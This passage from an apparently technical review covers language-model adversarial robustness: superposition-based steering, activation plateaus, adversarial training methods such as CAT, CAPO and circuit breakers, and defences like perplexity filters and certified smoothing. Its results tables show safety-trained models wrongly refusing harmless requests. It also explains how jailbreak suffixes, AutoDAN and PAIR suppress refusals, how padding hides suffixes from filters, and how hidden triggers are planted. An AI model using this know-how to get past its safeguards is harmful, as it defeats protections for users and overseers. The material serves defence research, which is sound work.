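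They then measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards tokens associated with the target. As the geometry of overlapping directions predicts, adding feature directions had more effect when the overlap was greater, even after they controlled for similarity in meaning. The experiment also showed that the change reaches the output, although the effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

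Gradients worked about ten times as well, but their effect hardly depended on the amount of interference. The gradient for the target's own text worked less well than those for the interfering features. Overlap between the measured directions does not easily explain these results, so the gradients were probably changing something else too.

In the neuron experiments, neurons connected to more features generally had more influence on the output. A few were connected to more than 500 features. Amplifying these neurons changed the output greatly, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections.

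### Carrying the effect to larger models

To see whether other models share these overlaps, Gong and colleagues found interfering features that appeared in both small models and used their text as prompts for larger ones. This requires no access to the larger model's activations. The table gives the share of tests in which tokens of the target type rose into the model's 30 most likely next tokens:

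| Target | Larger model | Text for the target itself | Text for strongly interfering features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 10.2% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 48.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.6% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
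| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 46.8% | 20.4% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3% | 48.2% | 42.2% |

Text for interfering features beat the random baseline in every row, but by at most 6 percentage points. The difference for science in Gemma was not statistically significant. For numbers, text for weakly interfering features did slightly better than text for strongly interfering ones in two of the three models. Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. The overlaps therefore seem to transfer to some extent, but they would give an attacker only a small advantage over random text.

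Adding gradient vectors to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had a much larger effect. It raised related tokens into the top ten more than 95 percent of the time for locations, names and emotions when the strength was carefully chosen. However, this method requires access to the model's activations, so the result is little evidence of what someone could do through a chat window.

The features may also be somewhat related. Gong and colleagues used two language models to look for hidden connections in 459,229 of the shared pairs, and at least one model found a plausible connection in 27.7 percent of them. In a separate test, a language model compared 3,800 strongly interfering pairs with weakly interfering ones that had equally dissimilar descriptions. It rated the strongly interfering pair as more related 64.3 percent of the time.

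One pair linked Beethoven with frustration and suffering, which might reflect how often texts mention his deafness. Gong and colleagues' ICLR 2026 poster illustrates steering along a "Beethoven" direction while a model completes a sentence about someone trying a recipe. If training text creates such associations, different models should learn similar overlaps, as in Stevinson and colleagues' account of why attacks transfer. But the shift would then partly reflect meaning, not only interference from packing too many features into too few dimensions.

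### Activation plateaus

Trained models dampen many small disturbances. If every disturbance passed through to the output, overlapping features would cause constant errors. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that gradually moved an activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed over long stretches and then changed quickly. These flat stretches are called activation plateaus, and Gupta and colleagues' flat regions around the days of the week are an example.

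Models with random weights did not have such regions. The boundaries between regions sharpened during training and were sharper in larger models. Moving from one prompt to another usually crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switched on or off along the way. The number of units that switch is therefore a poor guide to how much the output changes. This was also the problem with using such counts as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

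A model's sensitivity to a change in its activations also depends on the direction of the change. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same length. In later work, this difference looked less extreme when the baseline was more realistic than random vectors. In another experiment, removing a feature affected performance much more than doubling its strength, so opposite changes along one direction can have unequal effects.

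Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers draw disturbed activations back towards "basins", regions that produce coherent text. They found that steering along a meaningful direction can move an activation from one basin to another. The model was more likely to switch to the target language when they adjusted the strength of the push to carry each activation across than when they used a fixed strength. The strength needed can therefore differ between activations.

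### Feature-specific error correction

A network that computes with overlapping features needs to remove interference without removing the features. It should therefore respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally long push spread over several. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

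They rotated an activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They measured how far the second-to-last layer's activation moved in response, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the angle for each direction alone and for a range of mixtures of the two.

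They summarised the results with an exponent *p*. In their model, the response to a push *v* depends on

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ|*f*ᵢ·*v*|^*p*

where *f*ᵢ are the directions of unit length and *w*ᵢ is the model's sensitivity to each. When *p* is 2 and two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture breaks the plateau at the same length as either direction alone. When *p* is above 2, the mixture has to be longer. For two equally sensitive directions at right angles, it has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as long, which is 1.05 times for *p* = 2.3 and approaches 1.41 as *p* grows without limit.

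An exponent of 2 would not be enough for error correction in superposition. The response would then be a quadratic function of the push, and such a function has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions. A model with more features than dimensions therefore could not be especially sensitive to every feature.

The main results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Type of direction | Mean *p* | 95% confidence interval | Median *p* |
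|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for the largest later change | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Main directions of variation in activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

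The contrasting prompts differed in properties such as gender, wealth, tense, natural language or programming language. Directions from randomly paired prompts are the strictest control because they are also averages of differences between real activations, and lack only a consistent concept. The result for contrasting prompts held in the other five models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. As the researchers rotated the directions from contrasting prompts towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

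However, the effect is small. An even mixture of two features needs to be only about 5 percent longer than a push along one of them. If the formula also held for 100 equally sensitive features, a push spread evenly over all of them would need to be about 35 percent longer. These figures are for the total change in a late activation, so they don't contradict the earlier calculation that a random push must be about 64 times as long to change one particular readout by the same amount.

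The true effect may be larger, because the estimated directions probably only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. Using directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values in real models. But that network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact numbers.

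They also offer other explanations for the plateaus. Training may make models robust to small disturbances, or the layers may return unusual activations to the region where natural ones lie, without treating individual features separately. The exponent alone is also not enough to identify features. In preliminary work, a search for directions with a high exponent found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

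### How small a change is enough

Even a push along a feature's own direction can have almost no effect on a model's output if it is too small to leave the plateau. This may be one reason successful steering experiments, such as Srivastav's, used pushes larger than the natural distance between two languages.

But damping offers less protection against an attacker than against random noise. Pushing along a feature's direction is the best way to raise its readout, and feature-specific error correction would leave the model most sensitive to those pushes. It would suppress random disturbances more, which would widen the gap between the effects of random and chosen changes. An attacker can also look for an input near a boundary. Plateau experiments usually report the median response over a set of prompts, which can hide the few prompts where a very small change is enough to cross a boundary.

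A small edit to the text can move a language model's activations far enough to cross a plateau, even if no small change to the activations would cross it. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied added a limited number of tokens, but it moved the refusal readout from the level of harmful instructions to that of harmless ones. That is a large change for the model, since it matches the difference between two ordinary kinds of request.

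## Defences that change training

Adversarial training adds an attack to the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters *θ* to minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the network with parameters *θ*, *L* is the loss for the correct output *y*, and E is the average over training examples. The attacker seeks the inner maximum, and the defender seeks the outer minimum. For most networks, the defender can only approximate the inner maximum, for example with projected gradient descent, but for a linear classifier a formula gives it exactly.

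### The exact solution for a linear classifier

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the classifier's score be *w*·*x* + *b*. The margin *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss log(1 + *e*^(−margin)) falls as the margin grows. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the margin most. With a budget of *ε* per coordinate, it moves every coordinate by *ε* against the label and lowers the margin by *ε*‖*w*‖₁. The loss after the worst attack is

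log(1 + exp(−margin + *ε*‖*w*‖₁))

The defender can minimise this without running any attacks. For an L2 budget, the L2 norm of *w* replaces the L1 norm.

Suppose a coordinate has mean *ηy* and independent noise. Each unit of positive weight on it adds *η* to the average margin, and an attacker with budget *ε* can subtract *ε*. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates of mean 0.05, a budget of 0.1 means that each unit of weight lowers the average margin under attack by 0.05. Reducing these weights to zero raises that margin and removes noise, so training drops all 10,000 coordinates. A single coordinate of mean 1 would still contribute 0.9 per unit of weight, so training would keep it. With a budget of 0.02, the weak coordinates would contribute 0.03 per unit of weight and would be worth keeping too.

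The budget therefore acts as a threshold on each coordinate separately, no matter how strong the coordinates are together. This explains the threshold that Tsipras and colleagues saw when they trained a classifier on handwritten 5s and 7s. It also explains why accuracy falls, since the classifier loses whatever the weak coordinates contributed.

Ordinary L1 regularisation also penalises ‖*w*‖₁, but it adds *λ*‖*w*‖₁ to the loss, whereas adversarial training subtracts *ε*‖*w*‖₁ from the margin. Suppose an example has a margin of 5, ‖*w*‖₁ is 20, *ε* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.01. The margin under attack is 5 − 2 = 3, which gives an adversarial loss of 0.049. Doubling every weight doubles both terms, so the margin under attack rises to 6 and the loss falls to 0.002. With L1 regularisation, the same change raises the penalty from 0.2 to 0.4, which is far more than the reduction in ordinary loss. L1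 regularisation therefore limits the overall size of the weights, while adversarial training mainly affects how the classifier divides its weight among coordinates.

In adversarial training, the pressure on the weights also varies between examples. It equals *ε* times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label under attack. That probability is 0.7 percent when the margin under attack is 5, and 99.3 percent when the margin is −5. L1 regularisation applies the same pressure, *λ*, whatever the margin. Adversarial training therefore puts almost no pressure on a classifier that already resists the attack, but it can worsen the fit of a classifier that already fits the data poorly.

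### The cost of searching over tokens

A language model has no such formula, and an attacker who edits text has to search over discrete tokens. To train against that attacker, the defender must repeat the search throughout training. R2D2, a 2024 method, runs this search with greedy coordinate gradient. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues describe R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks.

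R2D2 limits computation by running only five search steps on an example at a time. Each step still tests 512 candidate texts, so one example takes 2,570 passes through the model. An attack on the embeddings needs only ten gradient steps, or 20 passes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs about 166 million passes, compared with 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO, the two methods that Xhonneux and colleagues propose.

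A single update of a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either of the new methods. At that rate, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days, and CAT's 780 updates would take 42 minutes.

### Training against perturbed embeddings

CAT and CAPO add a separate vector to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. They cap the L2 length of each vector at 5 to 30 percent of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The defender takes ten gradient steps to find the vectors that make a particular harmful reply most likely, then updates the model with those vectors in place.

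CAT's loss has three parts. The first raises the probability of the fixed reply "Sorry, I can't do that", and the second lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. In early experiments, the second part tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switched off each of the first two parts once it reached a set level.

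CAPO uses no ordinary conversations. It compares the odds of the safe reply against the harmful one under attack with the odds that the original model gave on the unaltered request. If *h* is the logarithm of the ratio between these odds, the loss is

(*h* − 1/(2*β*))²

With *β* = 0.25, one of the values used, the target for *h* is 2. Training therefore stops raising the odds under attack once they reach *e*², or about 7.4, times the original odds. Without a fixed target, the model could keep lowering the loss by refusing ever more firmly.

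Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models against text attacks that they had not used in training. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite a request repeatedly. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, followed by two measures of ordinary performance. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation out of 10, and the last column is the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered:

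| Model and training | Greedy coordinate gradient | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
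| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |

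Training on embeddings clearly helps against text attacks other than PAIR, which succeeded as often as before on Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT and almost as often on Mistral. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so its prompts may be too far from the training examples for small perturbations to cover.

The success rates are rough because each is based on only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could be as high as 7 percent. The paper's reporting is also inconsistent. The text gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40 percent instead of 60, and the results table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, although it is CAT in the text and the training settings.

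Two further tests support the link between the perturbations and the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-Mini on the same data without perturbing it, the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient changed by at most 2.5 points. When they trained with perturbations from one gradient step instead of ten, its success rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under greedy coordinate gradient. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that one attack can stand in for the other.

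The protection depends on limiting the size of the embedding changes. Without this limit, the attack broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones. An attacker who controls an open-weight model's embeddings can therefore get around this defence.

### Refusals that benchmarks miss

How much these methods appear to reduce a model's usefulness depends on the test. CAT and CAPO lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 0.2 to 3.6 points. But researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, and run safety tests with the template. A model can therefore refuse most of what users ask and still do well on MMLU.

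Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions into the chat template and counted refusals. The original models refused none. R2D2 refused 308, or 5.4 percent, and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, or 3.8 percent. This Zephyr model had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests in a smaller test, so that test missed most of its false refusals. Mistral and Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT each refused 20 questions, and the two CAPO models refused at most 2.

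Much of the problem came from the training data, which is worded mostly as commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely, and it also answered some harmful requests when they were polite. It had partly learned to refuse commands, because the training examples varied in both harm and grammar and the model used whichever feature distinguished them from ordinary conversation.

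CAT and CAPO reduced this fault without removing it. On Mistral, CAT lowered the success rate of politely worded harmful requests from 42.5 percent to 15 percent. On Gemma, the rate fell from 5 percent to 0 with CAT and rose to 10 percent with CAPO, but each change amounts to only two requests out of 40 and may be due to chance.

Stronger training also reduced capability more. Among seven versions of Gemma trained with CAPO under different settings, some were very robust but useless, while others were slightly more capable than the original and less robust.

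### Why small embedding changes help against text

It is surprising that this training works at all. *MixAT* (2025) points out that a perturbed embedding generally matches no real token. The model therefore trains on inputs that no user could type, and an attacker's real tokens lie well outside the perturbation budget used in training.

One possible reason is that both kinds of attack must lower the same refusal readout, so training that makes the readout less sensitive to one may also help against the other. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies the question mathematically in a much simpler setting, a transformer with linear attention that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The researchers used the theory to derive an extra term for the training loss, then tested it on six language models against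 six attacks.

Other successors return to using some real text. MixAT combines embedding perturbations with attacks on tokens, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as improving on CAT and CAPO at a similar running time. The same paper reports that Fu and colleagues found that training against suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes up to a length proportional to the square of that length. Doubling the training length would quadruple the length the model can withstand. If this holds widely, a defender can train on short suffixes, which take much less computation to find.

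### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training, from 2024, adds the perturbation *δ* to the activations of a hidden layer and trains the model to produce the desired output anyway. A perturbation of length *ε* along a feature's direction changes that feature's readout by the full *ε*, without passing through the earlier layers. The defender can therefore train the model against a failure, such as the loss of the refusal signal, without knowing any text that causes it.

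In the original version, by Casper and colleagues, the perturbation raises the loss on the desired output, whereas CAT's perturbations aim at a specific harmful reply. The unseen threat that Casper and colleagues tested in text generation was a hidden trigger, a phrase planted in the training data that makes a model misbehave. Xhonneux and colleagues report that latent adversarial training made models more likely to forget such triggers in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues later used perturbed activations against harmful behaviour more generally, again without needing prompts known to produce it.

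Many perturbed activations may be impossible to produce with any text. Training a model to handle them uses capacity and may lower ordinary performance without stopping a real attack. Refusal feature adversarial training limits the perturbations to removing the activations' component along the refusal direction, because successful text attacks tend to reduce that component.

### Rerouting harmful activations

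Representation rerouting, also from 2024 and better known as circuit breakers, does not search for adversarial inputs during training. Its premise is that some attacks will get through, so it is designed to stop the model from continuing once it has begun to produce harmful text.

The defender keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs it on the same text as the model being retrained. The loss penalises any positive cosine similarity between the two models' activations on harmful text, and the distance between their activations on ordinary text. Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful passage is (3, 4). If the retrained model's activation is (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the penalty is large. If it is (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and there is no penalty. The later layers learned to continue harmful text from activations near (3, 4), so they should fail to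 do so from (4, −3).

Rerouting has an advantage over training against particular attacks, because different attacks may lead to similar harmful activations. But the loss covers only activations that the training text produces, so an attacker who can compute gradients through the retrained model could look for an input that reaches the same output through other activations. Rerouting may also spoil the answer to a harmless question, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, if it produces activations close to those of a harmful request. A fair test therefore has to include harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

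### Model size and the attacker's compute

Success rates from a fixed attack don't show what happens when the attacker uses more compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied model size, the amount of adversarial training and attack strength. They mostly used language models fine-tuned for classification tasks such as detecting spam, because these tasks have unambiguous correct answers. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and their Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The attacks added a short suffix to each text.

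Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20 percent of the time. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had received safety training, larger models resisted harmful requests better.

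Adversarial training improved robustness far more than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues created 200 attacked examples and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from clean and attacked text. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. In one comparison on spam, adversarial training lowered an attack's success rate from 50 percent to below 10 using only 0.001 percent as much compute as pretraining. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

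Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' classifier by more than 12 points. The type of attack may explain the difference. A pixel attack alters the evidence the classifier uses, while a suffix leaves the original text intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore the suffix without losing useful information. Because classifiers cannot refuse requests, these experiments don't measure false refusals.

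If the models had learned to ignore suspicious text near the end of the prompt, the same text elsewhere should still fool them. When Howe and colleagues inserted the attack 90 percent of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. With the attack at the start, no model was reliably protected, though they ran this test only once because of the compute it required. Training against greedy coordinate gradient carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a suffix. Training against random suffixes gave large models little protection from greedy coordinate gradient.

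For each model size, they also measured how much compute the attacker needed to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time as the defender trained longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship was close to a straight line with a slope below 1, which gave the attacker the advantage at every size tested. If the slope were 0.5, for example, and the defender quadrupled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker would only need to double theirs.

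Larger models shifted the line relating attack compute to training compute in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute than the training that resists the attacks, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. The slope also depends on the training method. They used greedy coordinate gradient, which takes a lot of compute, and note that perturbing activations might improve the slope for the defender. They did not test that method or circuit breakers.

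*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) revisited the question with chat versions of Qwen 2.5 at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computation to attack, partly because each pass through them takes more, but their robustness did not necessarily improve to the same extent. The extra computation per pass deters an attacker with a fixed compute budget but doesn't mean that the model is harder to fool.

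### Reducing the overlap between features

If overlapping features cause some of the vulnerability, a defender could try to reduce the overlap directly. Adversarial training may already do some of this, since it lowered superposition in some experiments. As an intuition for why, Gorton and Lewis suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that ordinary training reduces average interference on natural data, where harmful combinations of features are rare, while adversarial training reduces the worst interference an attacker can cause.

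They also expect that removing superposition would reduce a network's capacity, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one whose features rarely occur together. They did not measure this loss and had no way to change superposition directly in a realistic network. The direct tests come mostly from toy models and the last layer of image classifiers.

The simplest change is to widen a layer, which adds little computation. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy models, this removed the attacks once every class had its own dimension. In their CIFAR-10 vision transformers, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12 but hardly improved accuracy under attack. In a ResNet-50, a different type of image classifier, the same change raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.5 to 97.2 percent.

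Widening a whole language model would take far more compute. If a model with 4,096 dimensions holds 65,000 features, putting them all at right angles to each other would require 16 times the width. Because the main weight matrices grow with the square of the width, the model would need about 250 times as many parameters. Training would probably also fill the added dimensions with further features, as it did in Wilkinson and Anley's toy models.

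Features may not need to be completely orthogonal if the network can recover them despite some overlap. Shi and colleagues review how wide a layer must be for this. A single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the few features that best explain an activation, needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number. But a transformer would have to perform that search within its layers, and the guarantee requires most features to be absent. A perturbation that slightly raises hundreds of features breaks that condition.

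A defender could instead keep the model's width and arrange the feature directions better, as Stevinson and colleagues did when they kept one class in a toy model at right angles to the rest. This protects only the isolated class and, because the number of dimensions is fixed, leaves less room for the others. They also cite Wiedeman and Wang, who found that making features less correlated reduced the transfer of attacks between models. That would help against an attacker who has to build the attack on another model, but not against one who has the target model's weights.

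Weaker regularisation is the easiest proposal to implement, because it only requires changing one training setting. But Stevinson and colleagues did not report how often attacks succeeded or what happened to clean accuracy in their weight-decay experiment, so the proposal's value as a defence is unknown. Weaker regularisation could also do harm, since the boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers tilted most when regularisation was too weak.

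## Defences that act on inputs and activations

A developer who cannot retrain a model can change the input text before it reaches the model, or change the activations while the model runs. An attack succeeds when many small effects on the output have the same sign and add up. A defence can scramble those signs, limit the changes an attacker can make, or check the activations for the resulting shift.

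### Rewriting and filtering the prompt

An adversarial suffix consists of tokens that a search selected for their combined effect on a particular model. Paraphrasing the prompt with another model before it reaches the target model removes most of those tokens. The replacements express the same request, but they were not selected to align with the target's gradient, so their side effects mostly cancel.

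Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this with ChatGPT as the paraphraser. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each model complied:

| Model | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased | Without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

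Paraphrasing the prompt cancelled the effect of the adversarial suffix, but Alpaca stayed unsafe because it complies with almost every harmful request even without one. Paraphrasing ordinary instructions also lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 15 percent, perhaps partly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

Retokenising is a milder change that keeps the text but splits it into smaller tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying", so the model receives different embeddings from the ones the attacker optimised. At the setting that worked best, the suffix's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79 to 52 percent. But Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix roughly doubled, to 11 percent, and Guanaco's rose from 31 to 33 percent. Safety training on normally tokenised requests may carry over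 less well to the same words split into smaller tokens.

A perplexity filter limits which tokens an attacker can use by blocking text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient usually look like gibberish, so their perplexity is very high. However, ordinary text in a long prompt can lower the overall perplexity enough to hide the suffix. Twenty suffix tokens with a probability of 1/10,000 each, after 60 ordinary tokens at 1/20, give an overall perplexity of only about 95. A windowed filter therefore checks short stretches of text separately.

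Both filters caught nearly every suffix that Jain and colleagues tried. However, one also flagged 6 percent of ordinary instructions and the other flagged 9 percent. That is far too many to reject, but a developer could send flagged prompts to a second check instead. Neither filter is likely to stop attacks such as PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompt, because that text is fluent.

### Randomised smoothing

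Another defence runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ* to every coordinate and prove that no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change the majority answer.

Suppose there are two classes, and the original classifier labels a noisy copy of *x* as A with probability *p* > 1/2. An attacker who adds *δ* to *x* shifts every noisy copy by *δ*. The majority label stays A as long as the classifier still labels more than half of the shifted copies as A.

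The defender knows *p* but not where the errors lie, and so has to assume the worst arrangement. In the original cloud, the errors have a total probability of 1 − *p*. They do the most damage at the points that the move makes most probable. At a point *z*, the move multiplies the probability density by

exp(*δ*·(*z* − *x*)/*σ*² − ‖*δ*‖²/(2*σ*²))

This factor grows with *δ*·(*z* − *x*), so the worst arrangement puts every error beyond a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. It is a linear classifier whose weights point along the attack. To leave a probability of *p* on the near side, the boundary must lie at a distance of *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by ‖*δ*‖ uses up that much of the distance, and A keeps its majority until none is left. The guaranteed L2 radius is therefore

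*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the guaranteed L2 radius *R* is about 1.16. Changing each of 10,000 coordinates by up to *r* can produce a change with an L2 length of up to 100*r*, so the guarantee covers changes of only about 0.012 per coordinate. This limit is exact for a classifier that weights all 10,000 coordinates equally, because changing each one by slightly more than 0.012 in the worst-case direction flips its answer.

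Smoothing does not reduce the combined effect of small input changes aligned with a linear classifier's weights. The noise raises and lowers the score equally often, so the majority answer and the distance to the boundary stay the same. Smoothing helps when a classifier's boundary bends sharply or leaves small pockets of errors near natural inputs, because the noise averages over them.

The defender also has to estimate *p* by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get label A, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident only that *p* is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 for *σ* = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get label A, the radius rises to 1.60, but each copy requires a full pass through the model.

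On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test photographs as correctly classified under any change of L2 length below 0.5, and 12 percent at a length of 3. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy to 67 percent for the first guarantee and 44 percent for the second. For a photograph with 150,000 coordinates, a radius of 0.5 covers changes to every coordinate at once only if each is at most about 0.0013, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image file. Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, so the noise level *σ* and the certified radius can grow with resolution. Symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only a sphere around the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reviews attempts to certify other shapes.

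### Certificates for token changes

For text, the defender can randomly mask or replace tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive guarantees for a safety detector, a model that judges whether a prompt is harmful. Suppose the defender masks each token with probability *β*, and an attacker has changed *d* tokens. With probability *β*ᵈ the masks cover all *d* of them, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the detector's average score from *p* to no less than

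*p* − (1 − *β*ᵈ)

Suppose the detector's average score *p* is 0.95 and a prompt is flagged if the average is at least 0.5. If the defender masks half the tokens, changing a single token could lower the average to 0.45, so the prompt is not guaranteed to be flagged. Masking 90 percent protects against five changed tokens, but the detector then has to recognise harmful requests from a tenth of their text.

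Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary gives a guarantee at least as large. Chen and colleagues used this method to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt, and one based on Llama 3 8B against an average of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a suffix. Both averages are below the 20 tokens in the suffixes that Jain and colleagues tested, and a paraphrase can replace every token in the prompt.

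No attack within a certificate's limit can change the detector's decision, even one that nobody has thought of. But the decision may still be wrong, and the chatbot's reply may still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues discuss certifying the reply itself but consider it difficult in practice. *CluCERT* (2025) covers synonym substitutions instead, and describes the use of smoothing for text as still limited.

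Some guarantees also depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeds. The proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that changing a certain number of characters in the adversarial suffix always disables it. If the attack fails on each copy with probability 0.8, a vote over 11 copies stops it 98.8 percent of the time. If that probability is 0.4, a vote over five copies stops it 32 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single copy.

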